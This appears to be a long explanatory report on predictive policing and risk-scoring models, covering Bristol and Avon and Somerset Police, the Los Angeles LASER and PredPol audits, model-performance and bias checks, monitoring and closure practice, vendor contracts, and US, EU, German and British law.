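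The non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project in 2023 for Bristol and for Somerset Council, which was planning a similar system. WIRED obtained its report of more than 100 pages through a records request. The reviewers found that the database itself helped child protection staff and could lead to "timelier responses", but they called the risk scores the project's "weakest element". They wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

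That gap leaves basic questions open, such as which data the criminal exploitation score used. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes the score as a sum of risk factors in police data, with no predictive model. Wilding and Burgess report that it also used rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. If the council's description is right, losing the council's data should not have affected the score, and the complaints about the score would need another explanation.

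The council shut down both exploitation models in May 2023, according to a disclosure obtained for The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026). Staff had called them "not fit for operational use". Responses to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept any record of how they reached the decision. A page on the force's website that mentions events of June 2024 still describes exploitation models that the force builds for the council and shares back.

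Keeping the database while dropping the scores was a reasonable choice, since the reviewers had found only the database useful. The public would have struggled to learn about this. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* web page reports the benefits of the database from the Social Finance review but leaves out the verdict on the risk scores.

Davies argues that the scores did little harm because staff neither understood nor valued them. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first and police used them to look for possible abusers. A log of who opened each score and what they did next would have done much to settle the disagreement.

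### Reading the force's performance figures

Avon and Somerset Police gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024. The journalists passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, which found that most of the models had low precision. The precision of a model for predicting burglars stayed below 10% for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have gone on to commit burglary.

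A list of predicted burglars from a model with low precision would be a poor basis for knocking on doors, though low precision doesn't prove the model useless, because burglars are rare. Eticas also found that the performance figures for various models shifted sharply, which it considered unusual for well-governed models in operational use.

The force replied that it had never deployed some of the models, including the one for burglary, and that the audits had continued automatically using a "static file" that nobody had deleted. If so, the burglary model's errors harmed no one, and an unchanging file would explain why its precision stayed low for years, but not sharp shifts in precision. The reply also means the force was auditing live and abandoned models side by side, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

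Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) gives test results for the nine models the force listed in 2025. The general reoffending model has an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%, which means it had flagged 33.9% of the people who did reoffend.

Together, these three figures imply that about 1% of the people tested reoffended. For every 100,000 people:

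- About 975 reoffended, and the model flagged 331 of them and missed 644.
- It also flagged 107 people who did not reoffend.
- It was wrong 751 times, which gives the accuracy of 99.2%.

A model that predicted nobody would reoffend would be 99.0% accurate. A precision of 75% is good for a list of this kind, but a supervisor who relied on the list to find repeat offenders would miss two out of three.

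The force also gave a fourth figure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which sums up a model's right and wrong answers in one number. On any single test, the MCC can't be higher than the square root of precision times recall. For the reoffending model that limit is 0.51, but the force reported 0.71. Six of the other eight models also exceed their limits, one of them only in the third decimal place. The figures may come from different tests, or the formula may be wrong. An auditor could find out in minutes from the counts of right and wrong flags, but the force replied that it does not record them.

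Some of the other results look too good. The model for adults who repeat violent offences has a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%, meaning it missed almost no one. By comparison, Chicago's model for forecasting who would be shot was right about one name in nine. Predicting known offenders' next violent offence may be easier, but not by enough to explain the gap. Leakage is a more likely explanation. It happens when the input data already contain the outcome, for instance because the test includes offences that officers had recorded before the model ran.

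### A bias check that could not find bias

When asked about discrimination, the force supplied a screenshot of a "bias check app". The app compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and reported "no significant difference". Eticas objected that tracking ethnicity in this way does not test whether a model treats people unequally.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, gives both groups an average score of 20, and flags 100 people in each. Of those flagged, 60 white people and 30 Black people go on to offend, so the model has wrongly flagged 40 white people and 70 Black people. The app would show no difference between the groups. A useful check compares precision and missed cases for each group. Eticas found no detailed testing of this kind by ethnicity, gender or income.

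The force says that it keeps protected characteristics such as race out of its models, but other inputs can stand in for them. Researchers at Cardiff University pointed out in 2018 that some of the variables in Bristol's work could be proxies for poverty.

On its website, the force also says that a data science ethics group reviews each product and project. A spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met because no potential ethical issues had come up with any model, although finding such issues was the group's job. In 2016, the force's separate ethics committee asked for caution and for the public to be told how the analytics worked. It does not appear to have discussed the subject again after 2017.

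In *Our use of Artificial Intelligence*, Avon and Somerset Police now promises "clear ownership" and "ongoing monitoring and audit", and it told WIRED that it was looking for an independent party to review its models. The reviewer will need the counts, code and logs that Social Finance and Eticas did not have. Outsiders may have to press the force for these records. In July 2025 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that the force had broken freedom of information law by leaving parts of a request about its reoffender model unanswered (*Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary*, 2025).

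### What the Los Angeles inspector general could not measure

In August 2018 the civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles police asked its inspector general to examine PredPol and LASER. The findings are in the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

LASER, which began in one police area in 2011 and later reached 16 of the 21 areas, had two parts. Analysts drew LASER Zones around clusters of gun crime for extra patrols, and each area kept a list of 12 "Chronic Offenders". People got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a past violent crime. They also got one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, which department staff said meant a recorded police interview connected with a gun incident. Officers were encouraged to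 seek out people on the list, so this last rule could have raised a person's score after each encounter.

The inspector general found these gaps in the records:

| What the auditors needed to know | What the records contained |
|---|---|
| Who was on the list, and for how long | 637 names with a tick-box for "active" and no dates |
| Why officers had chosen each person | Zero points for 112 people, and a breakdown of points for only 255 |
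| The race of the people listed | Nothing, so the auditors looked it up for the 233 active people |
| What officers did because of the list | 2,250 entries, about half of which the auditors could not link to LASER |
| Patrol time in LASER Zones in 2018 | 138,498 hours, of which 51% came from parked, empty cars |
| Patrol time in PredPol boxes in 2018 | Two systems that disagreed, with 3,877 hours against 901 in one area and 9 against 373 in another |

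Much of the parked time was recorded only because three areas had drawn a LASER Zone around a police building, so the software counted the time that patrol cars spent in the car park. The auditors estimated that this accounted for up to a third of all recorded LASER hours.

Practice also varied across the eight areas the auditors visited. Two ignored the points system, five took informal suggestions from officers and three listed people arrested only for property crime. Two areas did nothing further with their lists, while another told patrol officers to try to contact the listed people every day. The areas were therefore running different programmes under the name LASER, and an average effect across them would have meant little.

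The crime figures could not show an effect either. Violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER Zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than the surrounding streets in seven areas, and the same or worse in six. In the auditors' year-on-year comparison of quarters, violent crime fell by 2% when patrol time rose by 23%, and by 9% when patrol time was cut by 17%.

The department's main evidence for LASER was an evaluation of Newton, the first area to use it, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but it comes from one area in one year. The evaluator was also the research partner that helped design LASER, and it received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal money spent on the programme. The department was still presenting the Newton result in 2018 and had no newer study of any other area.

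PredPol cost the department nothing in licence fees, but it used about 28,000 hours of officers' time in 2018 by one of the two counts, or roughly 15 full-time officers. In one month of location data, the auditors found 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and only about 5% lasted ten minutes or more. Most were probably cars driving through on their way somewhere else. Two boxes that contained police buildings had 458 and 189 visits. The auditors took some comfort from the short visits because they meant little intrusion for residents, but visits that short also mean the city was hardly testing PredPol.

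The inspector general recommended tighter rules and better records but did not call for either programme to close. The department had already suspended the offender list in August 2018. Police Magazine (2019) reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, announced in an April 2019 memo responding to the audit that he would scrap the list. The whole LASER programme ended that year, after complaints that it unfairly targeted Black and Latino communities. The department adjusted PredPol and kept it until 2020.

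These details come partly from the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020). The scandal also affects LASER because a false gang label could have put someone on the list. Gang membership alone earned five points, as many as a violent crime did.

### Reasons other forces gave for stopping

Most closures have come with a short explanation and no published evaluation. Kent Police, the first British force to try PredPol, said it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime. The Dutch police gave a similar reason for retiring CAS, and Rio Rancho's police found that they learned little new from their software. Chicago stopped scoring individuals when its federal grants ran out.

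Unlike the others, Hagerstown commissioned a study before cancelling PredPol. By then it had spent about $60,000 on the subscription over four years. In a day, an analyst could have found the address errors that caused the bad forecasts.

"We could not show that it worked" can mean that the software had no effect, or that nobody collected the data to measure one. In Los Angeles nobody had collected the data, so the city's experience is weak evidence against forecasting, but strong evidence that eight years of use will not show whether the software works without a trial.

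### Signs of trouble that appear before the statistics

Staff in Bristol noticed the problems before any formal review found them. One carefully checked a list of 30 names and emailed colleagues about each, but gradually gave up because it took so long. When staff stop using an output, that is sometimes the best available evidence that the output is bad, though managers tend to blame poor training. A log of how many listed cases staff open each month will show a decline early.

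Sudden changes in scores also need an explanation. An ETAS map barely changes from one day to the next, so if half its boxes moved overnight, the analyst should consider a broken data feed or a software update before suspecting a crime wave. Avon and Somerset Police stopped using SPSS, a commercial modelling package, in June 2024. The force must have rebuilt or retired any model that depended on it, and an auditor should ask for test results from before and after the change.

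A list can also be accurate but of little use. Suppose 27 of the 30 children on a list already have a social worker, and staff find that one of the other three needs help. Counting all confirmed cases, the precision is 28 out of 30, or 93%, but the list has identified only one new child. Staff should record whether they already knew of the risk to each child, so that the council can count new cases separately. Finding one new child a month could easily justify the work, but finding none in a year would not.

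Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the Avon and Somerset programme, reported that systems spread beyond their original purposes and that in some cases a single person was building the models. If that person resigned, the department could be left with nobody who can explain them.

### Monitoring with thresholds and a stop rule

Avon and Somerset Police says that it monitors models at regular intervals and turns them off "as appropriate". Without a number attached, that promise commits nobody to anything. A city should write down, before launch, which result will trigger which action. The thresholds below are examples for a system that flags 100 people a quarter and was right about 30% of them in its silent test:

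| Check | How often | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records arriving from each data source | Every run | A source sends nothing, or a third less than usual | Hold back new scores until the owner has retested the model |
| Names or boxes carried over from the last list | Every run | Well below the usual range | An analyst reads the new entries before release |
| Listed cases that staff open | Monthly | Under half, two months running | The owner asks staff why and records the answers |
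| Cases staff found by other means that the model had already ranked high | Quarterly | Fewer than a simple rule would have found | Suspend the model |
| Correct flags out of 100 | Quarterly | 20 or fewer | Investigate, and switch off after a second such quarter |
| Precision and missed cases by racial group | Yearly | A gap larger than chance would explain | Suspend the model until the owner can explain the gap |

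The threshold of 20 allows for chance variation. A model that is still right 30% of the time would score 20 or fewer in about one quarter in every 60. If its precision had halved to 15%, it would have about a 93% chance of scoring 20 or fewer in the first quarter.

The first check, for missing data sources, matters most because a missing source can be detected the same night, while a forecast for the next 18 months takes 18 months to verify. In Bristol, a rule that withheld scores whenever a source disappeared would have stopped the sexual exploitation model on the day the police dropped the council's data.

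Precision can also fall because the system works. If social workers protect the children on a list, fewer of them will come to harm, and the model's predictions will seem wrong. Since withholding help from flagged children to test the model would be unethical, a council can ask experienced staff to judge a mixed sample of flagged and unflagged case files without seeing the scores, then compare their judgements with the model's. For patrols, leaving a few randomly chosen boxes off the officers' list serves the same purpose.

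Some events should end the use of a model at once, whatever its precision:

- Nobody can find the code or reproduce an old score.
- The owner has left and no one has taken over.
- Staff are using the output for a purpose that the council never approved.

The model should also expire after a year unless someone other than its developer or the head of the unit that uses it signs a renewal with the latest results attached. Bristol City Council could have recorded a failing model in its 2018 *Think Family Database risk log*, which gives risks such as data getting lost in transit a likelihood, an impact, a countermeasure and an owner. Publishing the result is mostly voluntary. The UK government has a standard template for describing algorithmic tools to the public, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends it for the wider public sector, which includes councils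 and police forces.

### Old scores and the people they described

After a model is switched off, its past scores stay in databases, in emails and in the case notes of anyone who copied them down. In Bristol, social workers, the police exploitation team and school safeguarding leads could all see the scores.

On the day a system closes, the department should remove the scores from every live system and move one copy, with the code and access logs, to an archive that only auditors and complaints staff can open. It should delete the archive later, on a published date. Chicago's inspector general advised the police there to delete old scores, but deleting everything immediately would destroy evidence that an affected person might need. The department should also get written confirmation from each outside recipient that the scores are gone. A one-page closure note should record who made the decision,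 when, why and on what results. Such a note could have helped Somerset when it was planning its own system, and the Ministry of Justice, which announced in February 2026 that it would use machine learning to identify at-risk children.

The next step is to review decisions that relied on a score. The sexual exploitation model was flagging about 450 children in 2021. At an hour a file, one caseworker could review that many in about 12 weeks, checking whether the score had led to a referral, a police record or a warning to a school, and whether the other evidence justified it. Children the model missed also need attention. Staff told the Social Finance reviewers that some girls they knew were being exploited by criminals never appeared in the results, and others unknown to staff may have gone without help.

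People should be able to find out whether a model scored them without first having to prove that it did. John Pegram, who is preparing a legal challenge, had to hire solicitors before Avon and Somerset Police would confirm that he was in its offender app. The Bristol Cable describes a mother it calls Naila, whose 14-year-old son had a seizure after a man punched him outside his school. Police referred the boy to social services as a possible gang recruit. When Naila asked the council what information it held on him, it asked for a letter of consent sent from his school email account. The assault happened after the exploitation models had closed, and nobody has shown that a score influenced the referral, but Naila had no way to rule that out. *Information watchdog hits council with enforcement notice over subject access requests backlog*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that the information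 regulator has since ordered the council to deal with its backlog of subject access requests, after more than 60 complaints.

A letter is usually enough to notify an adult on a police list. It should give the dates the person was listed, the main reasons, who received the score and how to object. Four of the eight Los Angeles areas that the auditors visited never told people they were on the list. If the list concerns child sexual exploitation, the abuser might open the letter at home, so a caseworker who knows the child should decide how and when the child is told.

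## Contracts, law and remedies

When a forecast leads to an unlawful search or a frightening home visit, at least four parties were involved. The vendor wrote the model, the police chief chose to use it, the council may have paid for it, and an officer acted on the forecast. Each can blame another, and a resident has a different kind of claim against each.

### Who answers for a bad decision

| Party | What it controls | How a resident can hold it to account |
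|---|---|---|
| Officer | The stop, search or visit | A complaint or a lawsuit, though US law shields officers who did not break clearly established law |
| Police chief or sheriff | The choice of system, its settings and the instructions to officers | A lawsuit over the policy. In England and Wales, the chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful acts on duty |
| Council | In most US cities, the police budget and local laws. In England, only its own services and data | Elections, public meetings and records requests |
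| Vendor | The model and its default settings | Very little, because the resident has no contract with the company |

In Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a resident can sue a city only if the city's own policy or custom caused the injury, not merely because the city employed the officer. So if a police department sends officers to a flagged area but never writes down what they may do there, its lawyers can describe an illegal search as one officer's mistake rather than city policy. Pasco County's sheriff had less room for that defence because the programme consisted of home visits.

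It is often unclear whether the vendor or its customer is responsible for a system's settings. PredPol's chief executive said that the company advised against drug predictions like Piscataway's but left the choice to its customers. Without a signed list of settings, nobody can show who made that choice.

Cushing and Masnick describe a Border Patrol scheme that 404 Media uncovered, in which federal analysts pick out drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime and local police pull them over. Under Whren v. United States (1996), a traffic stop is lawful if the officer saw a traffic violation, whatever the real motive. The driver can dispute the violation but may never learn of the prediction that led to the stop.

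In Bristol, the council supplied data, the police built the models and council staff used the scores. Wilding and Burgess report that the team relied on "legal gateways" instead of asking residents for consent. These are powers that let public bodies share data to meet duties such as protecting children. Government reviewers who looked at the project in 2021 warned that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". Two years later, neither the council nor the police kept a record of why they had stopped using the scores.

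A council can also have no say in adopting software when the vendor supplies it for free. The Verge reported in 2018 that Palantir had given New Orleans free use of its system for years without key council members knowing. EFF (2025), the US digital rights group, calls this the "pilot loophole". Free trials avoid the normal purchasing rules, and by the time the vendor sends a bill, the council is voting on whether to take away a tool that officers already use.

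### Trade secrets don't excuse the buyer

Vendors often refuse to explain a model, claiming it is a trade secret. Courts in the United States and Europe have treated that secrecy as a problem for the public body that bought the product.

The leading British case is Bridges (2020), on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) explains that the Court of Appeal found the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet its equality duty. There was evidence that such systems misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, but the force could not check for this because the manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found the company's position understandable, but said it did not relieve a public authority of a duty it cannot delegate.

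A US federal judge reached a similar result in 2017, after Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers and dismiss some of them. The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. The judge reasoned that a court could overturn the district's policy without making the company reveal its formula. The same reasoning could apply to a person-based risk score that leads to harsher charges, although a score that only prompts a conversation would be harder to challenge.

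Getting records without a contractual right to them can be slow. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the New York police for records on predictive policing in June 2016 and had to sue. A judge ordered the release of some of them in December 2017. According to the centre, the department did not log who created or opened forecasts, so a court could not have ordered the release of that information.

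### Terms to put in the contract

| Term | What to ask for | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and export | The city owns every forecast and receives a dated copy each day, in an open format | Journalists could check Plainfield's forecasts only because someone had left them on an open server |
| Publication | The city may publish any result and share the data with researchers | SF Weekly reported in 2013 that PredPol gave some departments discounts in return for testimonials and referrals |
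| Inputs and settings | A full list of crime types, other inputs and weights, with notice of any change | ResourceRouter's public policy does not list its inputs other than past crime |
| Code and logs | An independent third party holds copies, which the city receives if the vendor closes or changes hands | Chicago's police never had their own algorithm, and Philadelphia's logs were lost after HunchLab's sale |
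| Pilot with a baseline | A silent test against a count of the previous 365 days, with a pass mark agreed in advance | Hagerstown spent about $60,000 before it learned that its forecasts were faulty |

A department can reasonably accept some secrecy, such as letting the vendor show its code only to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. But the forecasts and the list of inputs should be public, with exceptions for live operations. If the vendor believes a records request would expose a trade secret, the contract should require the vendor to identify the exact passage and pay to defend the claim.

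The renewal date matters as much as any of these terms. A city that records 4,000 of the relevant crimes a year, and needs about 1,900 of them to distinguish the vendor's map from a simple count, would have to run its silent test for almost six months. If the contract lasts a year and requires 90 days' notice to leave, the city has to decide by the end of the ninth month. The test must then start within about three months of signing, or sooner if the council wants to read a report before it votes. If the test starts later and the contract renews automatically, the city would be committed to a second year before the test is finished.

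The city should also be free to end the contract at each renewal without a fee, and at any time if the council withdraws funding. The vendor should then hand over the city's data in a usable form and confirm in writing that it has deleted its own copies. EFF cites a warning from EPIC, a US privacy group, that a city can lose control of its own public safety data once a proprietary system is entrenched.

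A renewal vote gives a council real power over a surveillance contract. EFF counted at least 23 US jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected contracts for Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in 2025. Austin let its pilot expire. EFF campaigns against these cameras, and many of the objections were about immigration enforcement, so the count is weak evidence of how councils would treat crime forecasts. Denver's mayor, however, extended the city's Flock contract after the council had unanimously rejected it, so a council should check who has the authority to sign.

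### What local laws in the US cover

A contract binds one vendor, while a local law applies to whatever the police buy next. The main American examples differ in what they restrict:

| Law | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, 2020 | Bans software that predicts where crime will happen, who will commit it or who will be affected | Platforms that join and search records without making a prediction |
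| Oakland, 2021 | Bans software that forecasts high-risk places, times or people | Programs that only map past crime |
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | Requires council approval for predictive policing and facial recognition | Systems regulated by Pennsylvania's state justice network |
| Surveillance ordinances, such as those in Seattle and San Francisco | Require council approval, a written use policy and regular reports | Often dispatch and records systems, and sometimes place-based forecasts |
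| New York City, 2020 | Makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance tool | Any power for the council to refuse |

Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing changed little in practice, because the city's police chief had already stopped using PredPol in 2017. The council can still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology, and that the technology safeguards civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Few products on sale today could meet the research requirement.

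Oakland's ban sensibly exempts maps of past crime, since police need to know where burglaries happened. But officers could follow an annual hot spot map to nearly the same corners as a forecast, and if the map included drug arrests, it would create the same feedback loop. The ban does more to stop person-based scores, which have no such substitute.

Data platforms are the largest gap in surveillance ordinances. These ordinances usually cover tools that collect or process information about identifiable people, such as cameras and phone trackers, and often exempt the police department's own dispatch and records systems. A company such as Peregrine can argue that it only connects records the police already hold. Place-based forecasts can also fall outside an ordinance because they identify areas on a map, not people. A council that wants a vote on these products should explicitly include software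 that ranks places, scores people or searches across databases.

English councils have no such powers over the police. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime*, a campaign page from a British digital rights organisation, asks residents to write to their councillors and demand a ban. A council can stop its own scoring, refuse to share its records and publicly press the chief constable, but it can't forbid the police to buy software. Withholding data is a powerful but clumsy way to put pressure on the police. When the councils around Bristol did not agree to share theirs, the police kept running the exploitation models on weaker data.

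### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The EU has the most specific law on crime prediction, and its ban is narrower than many news reports suggest. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act applies when three conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It does so based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

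Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur dates the ban to 2 February 2025 in *Prohibited practices*.

In most cases, whether the ban applies depends on the word "solely". Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which were published the same month and are not legally binding, the ban would cover a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It would probably also cover a tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Any other information a force adds to avoid the ban has to be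 "real, substantial and meaningful".

An officer's signature alone therefore does not make a prohibited score lawful, because the limit concerns the evidence behind the assessment. An arrest for violence is a verifiable event, but without a conviction it does not establish that the person was violent. A list like Chicago's later ones, which counted such arrests along with age and gang affiliation, might or might not be prohibited. Chicago's first list predicted who would be killed, so the wording of the ban on predicting offenders would not have covered it, even though officers searched it for suspects.

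Place-based forecasts fall outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime to guide patrols. The position changes if the police then use an area's score to assess someone who lives there. The guidelines do not clearly address the reverse case, in which personal data is used to score areas, as when the Dutch CAS counted known suspects living near each map square.

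Person-based scores that escape the ban are usually "high-risk" systems, with duties that include human oversight by trained staff who can stop the system. Scores for a person's risk of becoming a victim are also high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Until December 2027, a European police force can run a lawful risk score without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection law still applies.

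If the European Commission keeps to its draft, forecasts of places will not face the duties for high-risk AI systems even in 2027. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) excludes neighbourhood crime scores from the high-risk list unless they involve profiling individuals. It also excludes software, similar to Milan's KeyCrime, that links similar crimes into a series and forecasts the next one without naming anyone.

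Some governments wanted the list kept short. Council of the EU (2026) records that in January 2026 Ireland, speaking for a group of member states, warned that the guidelines should not undermine existing police tools through overly broad requirements. Regulators could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action. Each member state also decides to what extent it can fine its own public authorities.

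### The German ruling on data platforms

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has restricted police data-analysis platforms, which American ordinances tend to miss, more than the AI Act does. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically analyse their combined databases. Hesse was already doing so with hessenDATA, which is built on Palantir software. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

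The judges accepted automated analysis in principle, but reasoned that joining old records can reveal something new about a person, which is a further intrusion beyond the original collection. The intrusion grows with the amount and sensitivity of the data and the power of the method, and software that rates how dangerous a person is counts as especially intrusive. The more intrusive the analysis, the more concrete the danger must be before police may run it. Both laws had allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent crime without setting a sufficient threshold.

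Any council can apply this reasoning, even without a constitutional court. A search that links housing, family and police records about one person should have a different approval rule from a search of a single burglary file, even if staff run both from the same screen.

### Can a forecast justify a stop?

US police need reasonable suspicion of a specific person to stop them against their will. Being in a high-crime area counts toward that suspicion but is not enough alone, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Illinois v. Wardlow (2000). A prediction box marks a location, and usually no crime of the predicted type happens there during the shift, so the box adds very little suspicion about any one person walking through it.

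The closest case is United States v. Curry, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. Officers from a specialist unit in Richmond, Virginia, were patrolling an area with several recent shootings when they heard gunfire. Within a minute they found several men walking away, but they had nothing to connect any of them to the shots. The officers shone torches on the men and told them to show their waistbands, and after a struggle they found a gun on Billy Curry. By nine votes to six, the court ruled that the stop was unlawful and the gun could not be used as evidence.

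The judges argued about predictive policing in their separate opinions. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, defended sending officers to places where data show violence and feared that the ruling would discourage the practice. Judge Thacker replied that such methods can amount to racial profiling. But the officers were responding to gunshots, not a software forecast, so the court did not decide how much weight a forecast carries. No US appeals court appears to have settled that question.

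The remedy in Curry was the exclusion of evidence, which helps only people found with something incriminating. Most people stopped on an over-policed block are searched and released, so they have no evidence to exclude and would have to bring a lawsuit that may cost far more than it could win. A department can avoid the legal question by telling officers in writing that a box can justify patrolling a place but never stopping someone.

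### The British rules

Britain has no law specifically about crime prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, a 2026 workshop study of police AI, describes the British approach as led by each sector and mostly voluntary, and notes that police forces had published only two records under the government's transparency standard as of 2025. That year the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but the House of Commons did not adopt it.

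Three general laws fill part of the gap. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires forces to consider how a policy will affect different groups. It applies to place-based forecasts as well as to scores, which matters because a map contains little personal data for privacy law to protect. However, a force that has checked and considered the effects may still adopt a system with unequal effects. The Human Rights Act protects private life, and the Data Protection Act 2018 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing.

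Forces do not always meet even these duties. In *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App*, a reply to a records request, Avon and Somerset Police admitted that it held no completed data protection impact assessment for its Early Intervention App. It restricted access to a few users and arranged for an assessment. When another applicant asked which AI systems it was using or testing, the force interpreted the question as covering only standalone products and named four, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat. None of the four was a risk model. Requesters should therefore ask for "any model that scores, ranks or predicts" and avoid the term AI.

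In the most recent judgment, on 21 April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, according to the court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson is a community worker whom the force's cameras had wrongly matched to a wanted person, and Carlo is from Big Brother Watch. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a commentary by information lawyers, concludes that detailed, careful policies are the easiest to defend. The court accepted that the policy's requirements worked together to limit officers' discretion, and that the force could rely on its own operational experience of crime rates.

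That last point could help a force defend the way it chooses patrol areas. *The Data Brief*, from 5 Essex Chambers, notes that the ruling left two larger questions open. The claimants did not fully develop a discrimination argument, and the court did not focus on whether the technology was necessary under data protection law. A barrister from the chambers acted for the police, which makes its acknowledgement of these gaps somewhat more credible. The claimants said they would appeal.

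A police force that has not published its models or finished its assessments looks more like South Wales Police in 2020 than the Metropolitan Police in 2026. Both cases concerned facial recognition, though, and nobody has yet tested a crime forecast in court in the same way.

### John Pegram's request

The person most likely to bring that test case is John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol. In 2023 he first heard of Avon and Somerset's Offender Management App, which the force had built years earlier to hold data on around 300,000 people. Police had arrested him at an anti-fascist protest in 2017 for hitting an officer in the face. The officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident, but a court convicted Pegram of assault.

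In early 2024 Pegram asked how the force was using his data, and it refused to say. It did not confirm that he was in the app until he hired solicitors. In 2025 it told him that he had a profile but no risk score, because it had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. He still does not know what else the profile contains or whether officers see it when they deal with him. In July 2025 his lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge, which the civil liberties organisation Liberty supports. There appears to have been no court hearing by early December 2026, and the force has declined to comment on the case.

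Pegram currently has no score, which may make his claim harder because he can't point to a prediction about himself. It may also make the claim more useful to others, because it would test whether police can keep profiles for scoring on people who have no current score. Pegram wants the force to delete his details and scrap the programme, but a court is more likely to order the deletion.

Other residents can ask the same question at much lower cost. They can use a template letter, *Subject Access Request pursuant to section 45 Data Protection Act 2018*, to ask the force whether it has processed their data in the app and to request a copy. According to the letter, applicants don't have to use the force's standard form. Police may withhold information if releasing it would harm an investigation or crime prevention, so a refusal does not reveal whether a score exists. The applicant can then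 complain to the information regulator.

A September 2026 ruling suggests that courts will examine which records police keep. Warwickshire Police had recorded an allegation that an eight-year-old autistic boy stamped on a riding stable worker's foot and made threats. His mother said he was having an autistic meltdown. Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026) reports that the force misapplied the guidance when it refused to delete the record, breached the boy's right to private life and discriminated against him because of his disability. The ruling came almost three years after the incident. Pegram has a conviction and was an adult, so his position is weaker, but anyone whose score is based on an old allegation could ask the police to delete the allegation itself.

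None of these routes helps someone who lives inside a prediction box, because the forecast contains no data about them to request or correct. They can bring a challenge under the equality duty, which takes money and usually a campaign group, or try to persuade a council to act.

### Ban or regulate

Open Rights Group wants predictive policing banned. It argues that the software learns from flawed police data and so sends more police to communities that are already over-policed, and that people have a right to be "presumed innocent, not predicted guilty". Amnesty UK's 2025 report made a similar argument about data from discriminatory policing. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory and prone to misleading results, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

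The argument from innocence is that people should not be treated according to what others like them have done, so it applies even to an accurate model. It is strongest against person-based scores that lead to visits or harsher charges. It is weaker against place-based forecasts, which don't involve accusing anyone, and against scores that lead to a job offer.

A practical argument for a ban may be stronger still, because an inspector enforcing one only has to find out whether the software is running. Conditions on use need auditors, logs and people willing to switch a system off, and police forces have repeatedly lacked all of these. Avon and Somerset's ethics group, for example, never met.

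Liberty's *Predictive policing* now calls for regulation, although campaigners often group Liberty with the supporters of a ban. It asks for binding rules on data, compulsory independent tests before use, a named person responsible for each decision, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions that affect them. Liberty would ban systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory and keep any system that nobody can audit out of use. The audit rule would have stopped Bristol's exploitation models.

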